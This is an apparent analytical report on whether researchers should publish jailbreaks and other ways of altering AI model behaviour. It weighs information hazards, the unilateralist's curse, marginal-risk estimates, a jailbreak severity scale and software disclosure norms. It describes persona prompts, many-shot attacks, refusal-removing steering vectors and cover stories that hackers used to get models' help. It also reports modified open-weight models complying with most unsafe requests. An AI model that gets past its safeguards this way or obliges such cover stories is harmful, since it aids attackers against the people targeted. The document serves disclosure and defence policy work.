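*Involuntary In-Context Learning* argues that hiding its attack method gives little security because anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack. That doesn't follow, because an attack can be easy to use but hard to discover. Passwords are easy to type, for example, and people still keep them secret. Hiding the method is pointless only if attackers already know it or could easily find it.

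Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing rather than keep it secret, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. Trying to suppress a secret can draw attention to it, as happened when the British government tried to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* and turned it into a bestseller. Restrictions have also often served the people who keep the secrets, and an AI company may call a finding dangerous when it is mainly embarrassing. Bostrom adds that frequent exceptions could weaken the norm of telling the truth, which is valuable and fragile.

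### The unilateralist's curse

If several teams independently discover the same way to change a model's behaviour, and each considers carefully whether to publish it, the outcome reflects the judgement of the most optimistic team rather than their combined judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It applies whenever any member of a group can act alone and one action settles the matter for everyone.

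Suppose publishing the method would do slightly more harm than good, with a net value of −1. Four teams estimate this value and make honest errors, arriving at −2.1, −1.3, −0.7 and +0.2. The average is about −0.98, which is very close to the true value, and three of the four teams decide not to publish. The fourth publishes because it thinks publication would help, and the other teams' decisions to withhold the method then have no effect.

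Bostrom and colleagues calculate how often this happens. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and errors in either direction are equally likely. If *p* is the chance that one team wrongly judges a harmful publication to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* teams does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a true value of −1 and errors that have a standard deviation of 1 (so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth), *p* is about 16%. The formula then gives these results:

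| Number of independent teams | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The model assumes that nobody is selfish, careless or biased towards publishing. Real researchers build careers and reputations on papers, which would push the percentages up. On the other hand, the model assumes that teams make independent errors, while real AI researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so ten real teams may behave more like three or four. The danger also shrinks if teams can publish a summary, because a team that is mistakenly optimistic then releases less.

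Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a person in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The simplest way to do this is for the teams to talk to each other. But a team that has found a dangerous way to change a model's behaviour may not know who else has found it, and asking around could reveal the method to others.

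A team can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by assuming that its own estimate is the highest and asking what the true value would probably be in that case. In a version of the model where the average project is neither good nor bad, each of two teams should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four teams only if its own estimate is above 1. The team with the estimate of +0.2 would then have stayed quiet. Few people can put such numbers on a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that a team defer to existing rules, hold a vote, or imagine how the other teams would vote.

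The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group does too little. A review board whose members each have a veto would therefore suppress papers that most of them consider safe.

Critics doubt that the curse does much harm in practice. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most others in his position would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, adds other people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already hold people back, so anyone who opposes an action should point to a specific harm.

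Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could be real even if it has done good by offsetting too much caution. The essay itself accepts that weapons technology needs special care. Armstrong's answer is more useful for deciding when to worry. He argues that institutions usually catch an optimist's mistakes. For example, a drug researcher can safely pursue a doubtful molecule because years of trials will expose its side effects. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 he named future AI as an example of all three.

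When someone publishes a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can see it and respond. No such check exists when someone publishes a way to change an open-weight model's behaviour. The unilateralist's curse also limits what a cautious researcher can achieve alone. If 20 teams have the same finding, one of them will almost certainly publish it, and the other 19 only delay its release by withholding it.

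### The case for not doing the work

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, Rando argues that the field has produced too many similar attacks. He compares this to how research groups competed for slightly higher scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. The first jailbreak papers were valuable because they showed that refusal training fails when someone words a request differently. Later papers found ways to automate attacks. Since then, he says, many authors have exploited a well-known weakness slightly more successfully.

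He gives two pieces of evidence that these improvements matter little. The first is that researchers who test defences still use one of the original automated attacks, even though others have published many refinements of it. The second comes from research on buffer overflows, a classic software flaw. After the first famous paper, the researchers who made an impact found fundamentally new kinds of attack or built defences, rather than writing hundreds of papers on further examples. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* concludes that "we should be doing the same".

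Rando still considers a new jailbreak worth a paper if it breaks a model or defence that its makers claim is robust, or if it reveals a kind of weakness nobody knew about. It may also be worthwhile if it tests a new sort of system, such as a model that handles images or an agent that acts on its own. A new fictional scenario or way of encoding a request does not qualify, nor does a small change that gets an old attack past a patch.

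AISI's attack clearly qualifies, since it broke classifiers that two leading companies relied on. *Moral Combat* is a less clear case. Researchers already knew that persuasion works on language models, so Rando might call its attack a variation. The paper also reports that three common safety tests concentrate on harm and unfairness and neglect other moral concerns, though it notes that the AI system used to label the tests may have caused part of the imbalance. That finding could have been published without the attack.

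Rando's argument is mainly about wasted effort, and he doesn't claim that the papers he criticises are dangerous. But his argument also strengthens the case for withholding, because if a paper teaches almost nothing, even a small risk of misuse outweighs its value.

His post also records colleagues' objections. Some said that researchers are poor judges of their own work and tend to believe their paper is the exception, and he agrees that reviewers should help decide. Others said that small projects train people and build knowledge that may lead to something larger. He largely agrees, but would rather those people worked on more promising problems.

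Another objection is that a variation too dull to interest scientists may still be useful to the company whose model it breaks, because developers train against specific examples. But the company needs only a bug report, which the researcher can send without writing a paper. Rando's position is therefore more convincing as advice about what to publish than as advice to stop testing models.

### The argument from timing

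Anthropic defended publishing its 2024 paper partly because models could not yet cause a catastrophe but future ones might. It argued that weaknesses should be published while they are still fairly harmless, so that developers can fix them before stronger models arrive. This argument holds only if today's models can do little damage, the same weakness would otherwise survive in later models, and publication will help to produce a fix in time.

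The first of these stops being true as models improve. One reader of the LessWrong essay, defending caution, wrote that acting alone may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technology gives one person's mistake much larger effects. The US government's order of June 2026 suggests officials think AI has reached that stage, since they were willing to shut down two leading models over a single narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak was apparently mild, so the episode is better evidence of how worried governments are than of how dangerous the models were.

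Authors still use the argument. *All you need to break LLMs* says that raising awareness of such weaknesses is "at this point in time" more helpful than withholding the research. Anthropic and Arditi and colleagues said much the same two years earlier, about much weaker models. None of them named the capability at which they would stop publishing. If authors did so, for instance by tying their decision to a developer's own tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, readers could tell when the argument no longer applied.

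Timing can also count against publication, because a paper stays public after models improve. Anthropic published its many-shot technique in 2024. By late 2026, OpenAI's filters were blocking it completely on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a defence did arrive in time for that hosted model, although nobody can say how much the paper contributed. But early publication also gave the method to people who run open-weight models without such filters, and it may become more dangerous with each new model they download.

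Hope of a lasting fix has also faded. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". The company now aims to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive. If no developer can do better, publication can help make attacks more expensive but cannot be expected to fix the weakness before models become dangerous.

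These methods still need to be studied as models become more capable, because a failed safeguard on a stronger model does more harm and a good defence is worth more, but greater capability changes who needs the details. In 2024 Anthropic could reasonably publish the whole method. For the strongest models of late 2026, the same concern about future harm is a reason to warn the public early about the general weakness and give the working prompts only to the people who can fix it.

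## How much a publication adds to the risk

A paper gives attackers very little if they already have the method or would soon find it. Otherwise, some attackers may get the method only because of the paper. Authors who argue that a method is "already known" seldom say which of several meanings they intend.

### What marginal risk measures

Estimating marginal risk means comparing two futures:

marginal risk = expected misuse if the researcher publishes − expected misuse if the researcher withholds

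If a paper is withheld, its method still exists. Attackers keep searching for it, other teams keep working, and old prompts keep circulating. An author who compares publication with perfect secrecy will therefore overestimate the risk that publication adds. An author who considers only what attackers have today will also overestimate it if those attackers would have found the method next month.

This calculation covers only what attackers gain. Publication can also lead to a fix that prevents attacks, and an author has to weigh that benefit against the marginal risk.

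The added risk also depends on which tools the attacker would otherwise use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of this baseline "an open question" even for companies that assess their own models. One example is the jailbreak that led to US restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce what the jailbroken model had done. An attacker already using one of those models would have gained almost nothing from the jailbreak, though it might have helped someone with no AI model a lot. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted the restrictions lifted.

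### Already public, easily rediscovered or known only in parts

A method is already public if attackers can get it in a form they can use. The persona prompt that Ackles and Whitson analysed is public in this sense, because its creator posts the full text. *ADVERSA* claims only that the general approaches were well known, which justifies describing them again but doesn't show that anyone else has the exact wording. An author can check whether a method is already public by looking for the particular item the paper would release, whether an idea, a prompt or a program.

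Republishing a method that is already public can still add to the risk. Determined attackers would learn nothing new if the old DeepSeek jailbreak from *Security Stress Test* were printed again, but it could reach people who had never looked for it.

Calling a method "easily rediscovered" is a prediction about who will find it and how soon, and this varies greatly between models. At the prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a published universal jailbreak would have saved a well-equipped attacker about $58 on Grok 4.5. On Claude Fable 5, it would have saved more than $14,000 and might have given the attacker a jailbreak they would never have found themselves.

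It also varies between jailbreaks of the same model. CNAS describes reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies jailbroke Fable 5 within days of its release. FAR.AI searched in July and found no universal jailbreak for it. Anthropic had strengthened the model's safeguards in between, but narrow jailbreaks are also much easier to find than universal ones. An author who writes that others would soon find "such attacks" should specify whether they are narrow or universal.

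If attackers would have found the method anyway, publication only gives it to them earlier. A paper that appears two months before they would have found it allows at most two extra months of attacks, or less if the developer fixes the model sooner. An author who argues that attackers would have found the method anyway should therefore estimate when they would have done so.

A publication can also give attackers something new when every part of its method is already in the literature, if nobody has combined those parts before. AISI thought sophisticated attackers were probably exploring ideas like its own, but its code would still have helped them, mainly by saving them the months of work needed to assemble those ideas into an attack. *Paper2Skill*, which turns published attacks into reusable tools, raises the same problem.

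### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other teams released similar models and defended doing so with arguments from computer security, such as that attackers would build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when such arguments hold outside software, and proposed factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

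How much a publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge without it, which is called counterfactual possession. They might discover it themselves or learn it from each other. It also depends on whether they can absorb and apply the knowledge. They have to read and understand the paper, and it has to contain enough to act on without a large further investment. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. The researchers who built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, found that articles that had passed through its detector were harder to catch, which is a reason not to give a detector to everyone.

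Publication helps people of middling ability most, because experts could find the method alone and beginners can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what the researcher releases. A deep insight mainly helps highly skilled people who had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help people who can't afford the computing power to train a model. A release that takes almost no skill to use, such as a finished program for exploiting a software flaw, also helps beginners.

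Defenders benefit from a paper if they can understand it and didn't already know about the problem. The benefit also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system by hand in each building. People who read about the method learned of the danger, but most had no affordable way to remove it.

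Authors often argue that another team will publish soon, so publishing their own paper makes no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this consideration. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", because otherwise every team could excuse itself by pointing to the others. Their rule departs from the strict definition of marginal risk, which counts a rival's paper like any other source. The rule makes sense for a conference or a funder, whose decisions affect many teams. It is harder to justify for a single researcher who knows that a rival's paper is about to appear, since withholding their own would protect nobody.

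They also advise authors to consider where a line of research is heading. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 had said that users couldn't control the model's text well enough for it to be useful as propaganda. Within months, other models let users steer the text, for instance by supplying a headline. A researcher who finds that a jailbreak produces only muddled answers should expect someone to improve the jailbreak.

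Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which a software update can't fix. This reason is weaker for jailbreaks, because a company can change the safeguards on a model it hosts overnight, as a website's owner can fix a site. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model are more like the master-key locks, because each owner would have to replace their own. Their conclusion covers only security, and they say the wider benefits of open science may sometimes outweigh a loss of security.

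### A persona prompt, a many-shot finding and a steering vector

The factors lead to different conclusions about the main ways to change a model's behaviour. The persona prompt considered here is new and works on a hosted model, and the steering vector stops an open-weight model from refusing requests.

| Factor | New persona prompt | Many-shot finding | Steering vector against refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
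| Would attackers get it anyway? | The approach, yes; the exact wording, perhaps not | Probably, because it is so simple | They can already retrain the model |
| Can they use it? | Anyone who can paste text can | Anyone who can assemble enough examples can | Only people who can run and modify a model |
| Which defenders need it? | Mainly the model's developer | Every developer whose models accept long prompts | Researchers who monitor and repair models |
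| Is there a good fix? | Blocking the wording is easy, but the weakness remains | Checking prompts works better than retraining | Not for existing copies |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Yes, on a hosted model | Only on hosted models | No |

For the persona prompt, the balance favours telling the public that the weakness exists but sending the exact wording only to the developer. The wording would help beginners most, and the developer is easy to contact and is the only defender who can act on it. If thousands of people already share the prompt on a forum, the first answer in the table changes, and withholding the wording would do little to reduce the risk.

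The case for publishing the many-shot finding in full was stronger, because withholding details would have hidden little and many companies needed to know about it. No simple change to the model removes the weakness, which counts against publication, but other developers could adopt prompt checks as a defence. People who run open-weight models can leave out such checks, and for those models the finding probably helped attackers more.

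For steering vectors, the added risk depends more on which parts of the work are published than on the topic. A general method for finding such vectors helps researchers monitor and repair models. A finished vector that removes refusals from a named model has much less defensive value. A modified copy of the model has even less, and anyone who can download and run it can use it. Publishing the method but withholding the modified copy keeps most of the scientific benefit.

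The framework does not weight its factors, so an author who wants to publish can emphasise the favourable ones. Someone with no stake in the paper should fill in the table, or at least check the author's answers.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The June dispute also led to an attempt to measure some of this with numbers. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to write it. The scale runs from CJS-0, which means a finding is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Graders add up scores on four criteria:

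- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The score falls if the model produces good and useless results together and only an expert can tell them apart.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, and capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
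- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it because no repair is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unrepaired findings. The second reason covers methods that are known only in parts. In one worked example described in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. In another, a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

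Anthropic also applied the scale to Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in the widely used software Log4j. It imagined a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could, and gave the jailbreak a high rating. It then imagined a present-day model doing the same thing and rated that jailbreak CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

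Publicity can therefore lower the score or raise it. A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker once the information it provides is public, as with Log4Shell, but its discoverability score rises once the technique itself is public. An author who defends a paper by saying that "this is already public" needs to say which of the two is public. A jailbreak is fairly harmless if it produces instructions that anyone can find in a library, but a well-known jailbreak that produces something no library holds scores near the top of the scale.

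An author could use the scale to estimate marginal risk by grading the jailbreak twice, once as a confidential report and once as a published paper. The gap between the two grades is a rough measure of what publication would give attackers, and there will be no gap if the technique already circulates widely. Because each level is several times worse than the last, moving up one level adds far more harm for a jailbreak that is already serious than for a mild one. The scale doesn't count the repairs that publication might prompt, so it can't settle the decision alone.

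CJS also covers only cyber misuse, so it has no level for a jailbreak that gets help with a biological weapon, or for a persona that manipulates someone who relies on a chatbot for mental health support. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scale, which includes how many models and companies a technique affects. That is useful for disclosure, because a researcher has to warn each affected company.

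Resilient Cyber, whose author helped found a rival scoring project, compares the CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to research it cites, choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone works no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Security teams now combine such scores with data on real attacks. Likewise, a severe jailbreak that no criminal uses may matter less than a moderate one that thousands of people use.

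### Whether offenders use published levers

AI companies publish threat-intelligence reports about the criminals and government hackers they catch using their models. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, from January 2025, describes a handful of cases in which people pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and changed only the final request, for example to ask for ransomware. Gemini refused, and Google's analysts found no original or persistent attempts to defeat its safeguards.

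Later that year, companies described attackers who did better with simple cover stories. Google reported in November 2025 that one hacker got help from Gemini after claiming to be in a hacking competition. The same month, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The group told Claude it worked for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Such cover stories are persona levers in a broad sense, but a hacker could easily invent one without reading a paper.

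OpenAI concluded in its October 2025 report that offenders were mostly using AI to speed up old methods and not getting new offensive abilities from its models. This suggests that the models of 2025 added little risk, including through published prompts, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Offenders also get methods from each other. In February 2025 Microsoft described a network it called Storm-2139, whose members used stolen customer credentials to enter AI services and get around their safeguards. They sold access along with instructions for making forbidden content, including fake intimate images of celebrities. Such buyers don't need to understand the method or know where it came from, so one skilled reader of a paper could supply many unskilled customers, but so could someone who discovered the method independently. More recently, Barton-Cooper and Gleave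 have pointed to reports that the militant group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking.

The clearest case of people adopting a published method for changing a model's behaviour involves open-weight models. After Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction in 2024, hobbyists used it to remove refusals from many models and uploaded the results. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj examined more than 8,000 online collections of models whose safeguards people had weakened by this and other methods. In his tests, modified models complied with about 80% of unsafe requests, compared with about 19% for unmodified ones.

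In 2023, before Arditi and colleagues published their simpler method, hobbyists were already sharing models retrained to stop refusing. But one person who uses the simpler method can share the modified model with anyone who wants to download it. Nobody knows how many of those who download it intend harm. Many probably want to write violent fiction, do security research or avoid unnecessary refusals.

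None of this evidence measures marginal risk directly. A company may see in its logs that someone pasted a well-known prompt, but it usually can't tell whether that person would have found another way. The reports describe only people the companies caught. Someone who copies an old prompt is easier to notice than someone who adapts a new one, so the published cases probably overrepresent failures. Each company also chooses which cases to make public.

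Some misuse leaves the developer little or nothing to examine. A person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer sends no messages to its developer. Even with hosted models, some business customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their conversations. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that public testing began only in November 2026 for a system to help these customers spot misuse spread across many requests.

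There is even less evidence about the worst outcomes. Researchers have no major AI-enabled terrorist attack to study, so *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine predictions about how one might happen. The lack of a disaster so far is reassuring about older models, but it can't show how much a newly published jailbreak would add to the risk from a more capable model.

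### How repair time can reverse the answer

The risk a publication adds depends on how many attackers already have the method and how quickly the developer repairs the model. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A researcher finds a jailbreak for a hosted model. A few criminals have already found it and misuse the model twice a week. If the researcher tells nobody, the developer will take 30 weeks to find and fix the weakness. If the researcher publishes the working prompt, misuse will rise to 20 times a week, but the developer will start fixing the weakness immediately.

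| Repair after publication | Misuses if the researcher publishes | Misuses if the researcher tells nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: 2 weeks | 20 × 2 = 40 | 2 × 30 = 60 |
| Slow: 10 weeks | 20 × 10 = 200 | 2 × 30 = 60 |

Publication multiplies the weekly rate of misuse by ten, so it reduces the total only if it makes the repair more than ten times faster. If the repair takes three weeks after publication, publishing and withholding both lead to 60 misuses. Publication prevents 20 misuses if the repair is fast, but causes 140 more if it is slow.

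The premise that attackers already have the method is a claim about the weekly rate of misuse without publication. If criminals were already misusing the model 15 times a week, not publishing would lead to 450 misuses, and publication would be better even with the slow repair. If nobody else had found the jailbreak or ever would, there would be no misuse without publication, so no repair could be fast enough to justify releasing the prompt.

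The researcher could also warn the developer privately. Misuse would then stay at two a week until the repair, for a total of four if the repair takes two weeks and 20 if it takes ten. Both totals are lower than any in the table. Publishing immediately is better only if the developer would respond much more slowly to a private warning. In this example, the repair would have to take more than 20 weeks after a private warning before this option led to more misuse than publication followed by a fast repair.

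Developers differ enough that both rows of the table are realistic. Less than three weeks after the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic had a new classifier. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The pressure on Anthropic came from the government rather than from a published prompt. DeepSeek, by contrast, released a new model on which an old public jailbreak still worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers, gets no guarantee that developers will act on a finding, and that developers set their own timetables.

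The example assumes that every misuse is equally harmful. If publication mostly attracts curious beginners, the average misuse may do less damage, and the table then overstates the harm. But a simple count of misuses could badly understate the harm if publication gives the method to one capable group that had come close to finding it.

Developers cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. At the same invented rates, publication would lead to 1,040 misuses in the first year instead of 104, and the difference would keep growing for as long as people used those copies. In that case, releasing the prompt could reduce overall misuse only by helping developers protect later models.

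## How software security handles disclosure and how far that carries over

In the invented example above, warning the developer privately led to less misuse than publishing at once or telling nobody. Software security researchers have given developers such warnings for more than 25 years, after first trying secrecy and then immediate publication.

### From secrecy to deadlines

Publishing everything at once is called full disclosure. Researchers turned to it when vendors (the companies or projects that make the software) ignored the private reports Schneier describes. They often posted a flaw on a mailing list called Bugtraq with a working exploit, code that uses the flaw to attack a computer. Attackers therefore got the details the same day as the vendor.

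Coordinated disclosure is the compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. One early version came from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports of flaws and passed them to vendors since 1988. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, whether or not the vendor had a fix.

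Alan Paller, a security expert quoted in Government Technology, objected to the compromise because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also conceded that people would criticise CERT/CC whatever it did.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still applies the 45-day rule. The centre thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also argues that people who find flaws and have no responsible way to disclose them often feel they have to publish to force the vendor to act.

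Supporters of coordinated disclosure still disagree about who should set the publication date. Researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, let vendors decide for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team therefore began giving every vendor the same 90-day deadline.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor should receive reports and publish advisories, which are public notices about a flaw and its remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor should investigate and repair the flaw internally. Neither standard sets a number of days before disclosure, so in practice whoever reports the flaw or coordinates its disclosure sets the deadline.

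### A report from discovery to advisory

A finder can usually write straight to the vendor's security contact. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can ask CERT/CC to step in. These are the main steps in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* and its disclosure policy:

1. The finder sends CERT/CC a report and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and accepts or declines the case.
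3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and passes on the finder's name, unless the finder objects. It plans to publish about 45 days later.
4. During the embargo, the vendor works on a fix. CERT/CC may also tell trusted experts, operators of critical infrastructure and other vendors, including some whose products turn out to be unaffected.
5. One to two weeks before publication, CERT/CC shows the vendor and the finder a draft advisory. It includes a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
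6. On the agreed date, the vendor, the finder and CERT/CC can each publish an advisory that explains the flaw and how to get the patch. CERT/CC credits the finder and includes the vendor's side if the vendor disagrees.
7. The CVE record enters the public catalogue, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds its own entry.

CERT/CC can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. In September 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, took over hosting the online platform for coordinating disclosures from CERT/CC. French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, reports that the new version partly automates the publishing of advisories.

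Project Zero reports a flaw to the vendor alone and normally turns down other organisations that ask for the details, even if the flaw affects them. In its experience, sharing under embargo led to leaks and slower patches, and nobody applied consistent rules about whom to include. In 2025, however, it began publicly naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw. It considers this safe because all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that one exists.

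### Whether deadlines work

Vendors met most of Project Zero's deadlines. By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them before users could get a patch. In February 2015 it began offering 14-day extensions. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14 days. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

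These figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how quickly the same vendors would have acted without a deadline. Vendors may also have gained some of the speed by delaying other repairs. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to examine how publishing a flaw changed the time vendors took to patch it. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood stayed constant, the average wait would fall by about 60%. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

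Attackers respond to publication too. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records of the files downloaded to 11 million computers. They searched for malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether any of them had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

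Secrecy had therefore failed to protect the first victims, but publication brought in far more attackers. The 100,000-fold figure is the largest increase, and many later attacks probably hit people who hadn't installed an available patch. Still, a patch that arrives two and a half times sooner could offset only a small part of such a rise. Together the studies support giving the vendor a deadline rather than publishing immediately, because the prospect of publication puts some pressure on the vendor while most attackers still don't know about the flaw. But Arora and colleagues measured the effect of actual publication, and the threat of it probably has less effect.

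### The strain of 2026

Since then, AI has made flaws much easier to find. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers have the same tools, so they are more likely to find a flaw while the vendor is still fixing it. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 did this with Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

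Project Zero and Anthropic responded in November 2026 by shortening their disclosure deadlines. Project Zero will shorten its deadline in stages, because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws and might lead some vendors to stop trying to meet the deadline. It also stopped waiting an extra 30 days after a patch before publishing details, since attackers no longer need that long to study the patch. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, not jailbreaks of its own models.

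| Organisation | Days from report to publication | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | None announced |
| Project Zero | 90 | 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 | From 1 January 2027, 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for others |

Both Project Zero and Anthropic normally allow only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic hasn't always kept to its own limit. When it announced the change, it still hadn't published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

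Some maintainers of open-source software doubt that embargoes still make sense. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes were "bursting at the seams" (Stanley, 2026). These projects already limited embargoes to 90 days. He was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw that AI had found, and to give up on secrecy. In a later message in the same discussion, Coopersmith (2026) pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of internet name servers who seemed to agree.

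Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, went further and proposed refusing embargoes for flaws found with public AI models. Several groups using AI had reported the same flaw during a single embargo, and a criminal with a similar model could have found it too. Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat took the other side that October in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), arguing that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

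A shorter embargo helps only if vendors also work faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month there is a 30% chance that an attacker finds a flaw. The chance that no attacker has found it is 70% after one month and 34% after three. If the shorter deadline gets the vendor to repair it in one month, users are much safer. If the repair still takes three months, publishing after one month gives every attacker the flaw for the other two.

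The US government has set up a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the response to the large number of software flaws found by AI. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had promised too much, though the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

### The British proposal for safeguards

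In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI considered how to adapt this practice to jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses, in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. Professional Security reports that they proposed principles for programmes that offer bounties for bypasses and for programmes for disclosing them. They drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in which people attacked AI agents.

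Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports the NCSC's advice that a developer should define what counts as a successful bypass and address known weaknesses before inviting reports. The developer should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number. Reproducibility needs more attention with language models than with most software, because a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. A useful report therefore needs to include a success rate as well as the prompt.

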